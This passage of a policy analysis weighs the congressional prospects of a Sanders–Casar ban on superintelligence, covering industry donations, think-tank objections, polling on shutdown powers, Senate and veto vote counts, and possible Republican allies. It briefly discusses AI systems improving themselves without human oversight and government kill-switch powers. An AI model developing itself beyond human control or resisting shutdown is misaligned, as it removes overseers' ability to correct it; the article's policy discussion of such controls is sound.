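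Khanna also wants outside auditors, but his would report directly to a federal agency that could refuse a licence. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Sanders and Casar already accuse Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of failing to back up earlier promises, so they are unlikely to accept new ones in place of a law. The accord could still hurt the bans' chances, because Republicans who are uneasy about AI can now say that the government is already doing something.

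Even the Trump administration doesn't always rely on voluntary measures. Lieu's office noted that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The Kill Switch Act would give the government a proper legal power to shut down models, as it has already done through export law, so Trump may find the act easier to sign than a ban.

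### The AI companies and their money

Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call quotes any large developer for or against the Sanders–Casar bill. The companies' leaders have talked more about oversight in general. Cappelletti reports that calls for more oversight have put leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI at odds with Trump. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also said they might support slowing down if others did the same. They could therefore favour a pause in principle but oppose this one, which would begin without waiting for China. Meta's closest statement is its 2025 promise to "stop development" of technology it could not operate safely, though Meta would decide when that applied.

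An AI company has reasons to say nothing about the bill. If it opposed the ban, critics would quote its own warnings about AI, and if it supported the ban, its investors would ask why it was still training larger models. Because the bill is unlikely to pass, the company would gain little by taking a position.

The industry's political committees are more open about their views on regulation in general. Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, supports candidates who favour light national rules. Common Dreams reported that Casar singled it out when urging fellow Democrats to refuse campaign support from the AI industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These donations are weak evidence of support for or opposition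 to a ban, because a candidate could agree with Anthropic on testing and disclosure and still vote against outlawing superintelligence.

### Think tanks and free-market critics

Technology policy groups and free-market writers oppose the bill for different reasons, and a shorter bill would satisfy only some of them. ITIF's Daniel Castro objects to stopping progress at all, so rewording the bill would not change his position while it still prohibited more capable systems. Besides his arguments about China and lost medical benefits, he said that a ban "makes no sense" when politicians are worried about the cost of living, because AI could lower prices. He also said that "America should lead in advanced AI, not ban it".

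The main objection in Reason is that the bill would make people criminals for the AI they already have. A narrow ban covering only AI that improves itself without human involvement could avoid this objection, at least while people still direct the research. Reason would probably object on other grounds, since it generally opposes this kind of regulation, but a Republican senator with only this objection might be open to persuasion.

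### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its October 2025 statement. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. About 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That stretches the result, because his 95% is everyone who did not choose the status quo. Since 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement, at least 31% of Americans are in his 95% without having supported the waiting period. They may want ordinary regulation or have no opinion.

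The 64% is still a large majority, and most people would recognise the idea they were agreeing to. But the poll is more than a year old, its sponsor campaigns for the policy, and it predates the Sanders–Casar bill. Support might fall if pollsters mentioned prison sentences or a Chinese lead in AI, or rise if they mentioned the July break-in.

Lieu's office cites a more recent AI Policy Institute poll that found 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, support requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The office gives neither the exact question nor the number of people polled, and few people seem likely to oppose being able to switch off a dangerous machine. The figure helps explain why politicians like the Kill Switch Act, but people who support an off switch may not support a ban.

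| Poll | Date | Sponsor | Finding | What it says about a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% would wait for scientific agreement on safety | Supports a conditional ban, not a permanent one |
| Voters | By July 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 86% support a required shutdown ability | Nothing directly |
| Voters | October 2026 | Reuters | Most want new federal AI regulations | Little, since many kinds of regulation would do |
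| American adults | September 2026 | AP-NORC and the University of Chicago | 53% very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier | Nothing directly |

The environmental poll is consistent with November's ballot measures, in which voters also opposed data centres. Tom's Hardware attributed that opposition partly to noise, pollution and rising utility bills. Someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons may have no view on superintelligence, or may want the data centre built somewhere else.

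### The votes a ban would need

Once the present bill lapses on January 3, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. A Democratic majority requires at least 218 seats in the House and 51 in the Senate, where a Republican vice president breaks ties. The Senate count includes independents such as Sanders who caucus with the party.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and force a vote. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the ban. For each seat Democrats hold beyond a bare majority, they need one fewer Republican vote.

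| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 16 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 72 |

Democrats are very unlikely to vote unanimously for a ban. If ten Democratic senators opposed it, the sponsors would need up to 19 Republicans to end debate and up to 26, about half of the Senate's Republicans, to override a veto.

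Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. They can also pass budget bills with 51 votes under a procedure called reconciliation. Senate rules exclude provisions from those bills whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose, and a criminal ban on AI systems would almost certainly be excluded. A tax on very large training runs might be allowed, though Trump could veto that too.

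A more promising route is to attach an AI provision to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try this. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop one provision, and when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him with large majorities of both parties. But that bill had such broad support because members of both parties had already agreed on its contents. Republicans would refuse to agree to a defence bill that included the full Sanders–Casar bill, which would create a new department. A one-page provision on self-improving AI would be much easier to include.

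Republicans don't always side with the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision, popular with many AI companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. But many Republicans value the powers of states for their own sake, so voting to protect those powers was much easier for them than voting to create a new federal crime would be.

Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". He was talking about AI regulation in general. Investors also seem to take the possibility seriously, since technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because of fears the new Congress would slow AI development. But the Republican-led Congress passed no restrictions in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which was already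 a crisis of sorts. An incident that killed people would probably be different, and Congress might then pass whichever bill was ready, which gives Casar a good reason to have a short one drafted beforehand.

### Whether a short bill could win Republicans

Casar hopes a ban on self-improving AI could attract Republicans, and some in the party share his concern. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana raised a worry very close to Casar's when he urged federal agencies to evaluate AI systems that can improve themselves without human oversight, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. But Banks's letter also supported Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and the testing he asked for was voluntary.

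Pat Harrigan of North Carolina is in a similar position in the House. The Office of Rep. Whitesides quotes him as saying that AI is starting to help build "the next generation of AI itself" and that "we need to understand what that means". His monitoring bill would have officials measure self-improvement, and he could reasonably argue that it is too early to ban something nobody has measured properly.

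Josh Hawley of Missouri may be the most likely Republican to vote for a limit. He told Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). His bill with Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced models to take part in testing and to hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request, with stiff penalties for refusing (LegisTrack). Since he supports compulsory access to companies' most valuable secrets, he might also accept a rule about how companies use them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cosponsored the bill in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, although the industry's opposition could still stop it.

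| Republican | What they have supported | How far that is from a ban on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Banks (Senate) | Voluntary federal tests, including for self-improvement | Same concern, but no compulsion |
| Hawley and Blackburn (Senate) | Compulsory testing of advanced models | Accepts compulsion, but postpones the question of a ban |
| Harrigan (House) | Federal monitoring of self-improvement | Same concern, but no limit on companies |
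| Moran (House) | A required kill switch and government shutdown orders | Accepts stopping a dangerous system, but wants development to continue |
| Lawler (House) | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | No compulsion and no focus on self-improvement |

Even if Casar won all three senators, Democrats might be six votes short of ending debate, and well short of overriding a veto. His chances would depend heavily on the bill's wording. A bill that copied the Sanders–Casar characteristic about automating research could make today's leading models illegal, and Moran would find it hard to vote for that after saying AI should keep advancing. A bill that prohibited only self-improvement with no competent person in charge would cost companies much less today, and Republicans could describe it as keeping humans in control, a phrase they already use about military AI.

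He could also make the restriction depend on the tests that Banks and Harrigan want. If federal testers found that a model could do most of the work of building its successor, its developer would need approval to let it do so. Republicans could vote for the tests without agreeing in advance that there is a danger. But companies and the White House would put pressure on the testers, who work for the president, and an administration that opposed limits could make sure that they never made such a finding.

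Unless Trump changes his mind or a disaster changes enough votes, a ban will probably have to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029. The sponsors seem to have planned for this. Wu reported that progressives see the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". But the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over most AI research in 2027. If that is right, a law passed in 2029 would come about two years too late to stop the first self-improving systems.
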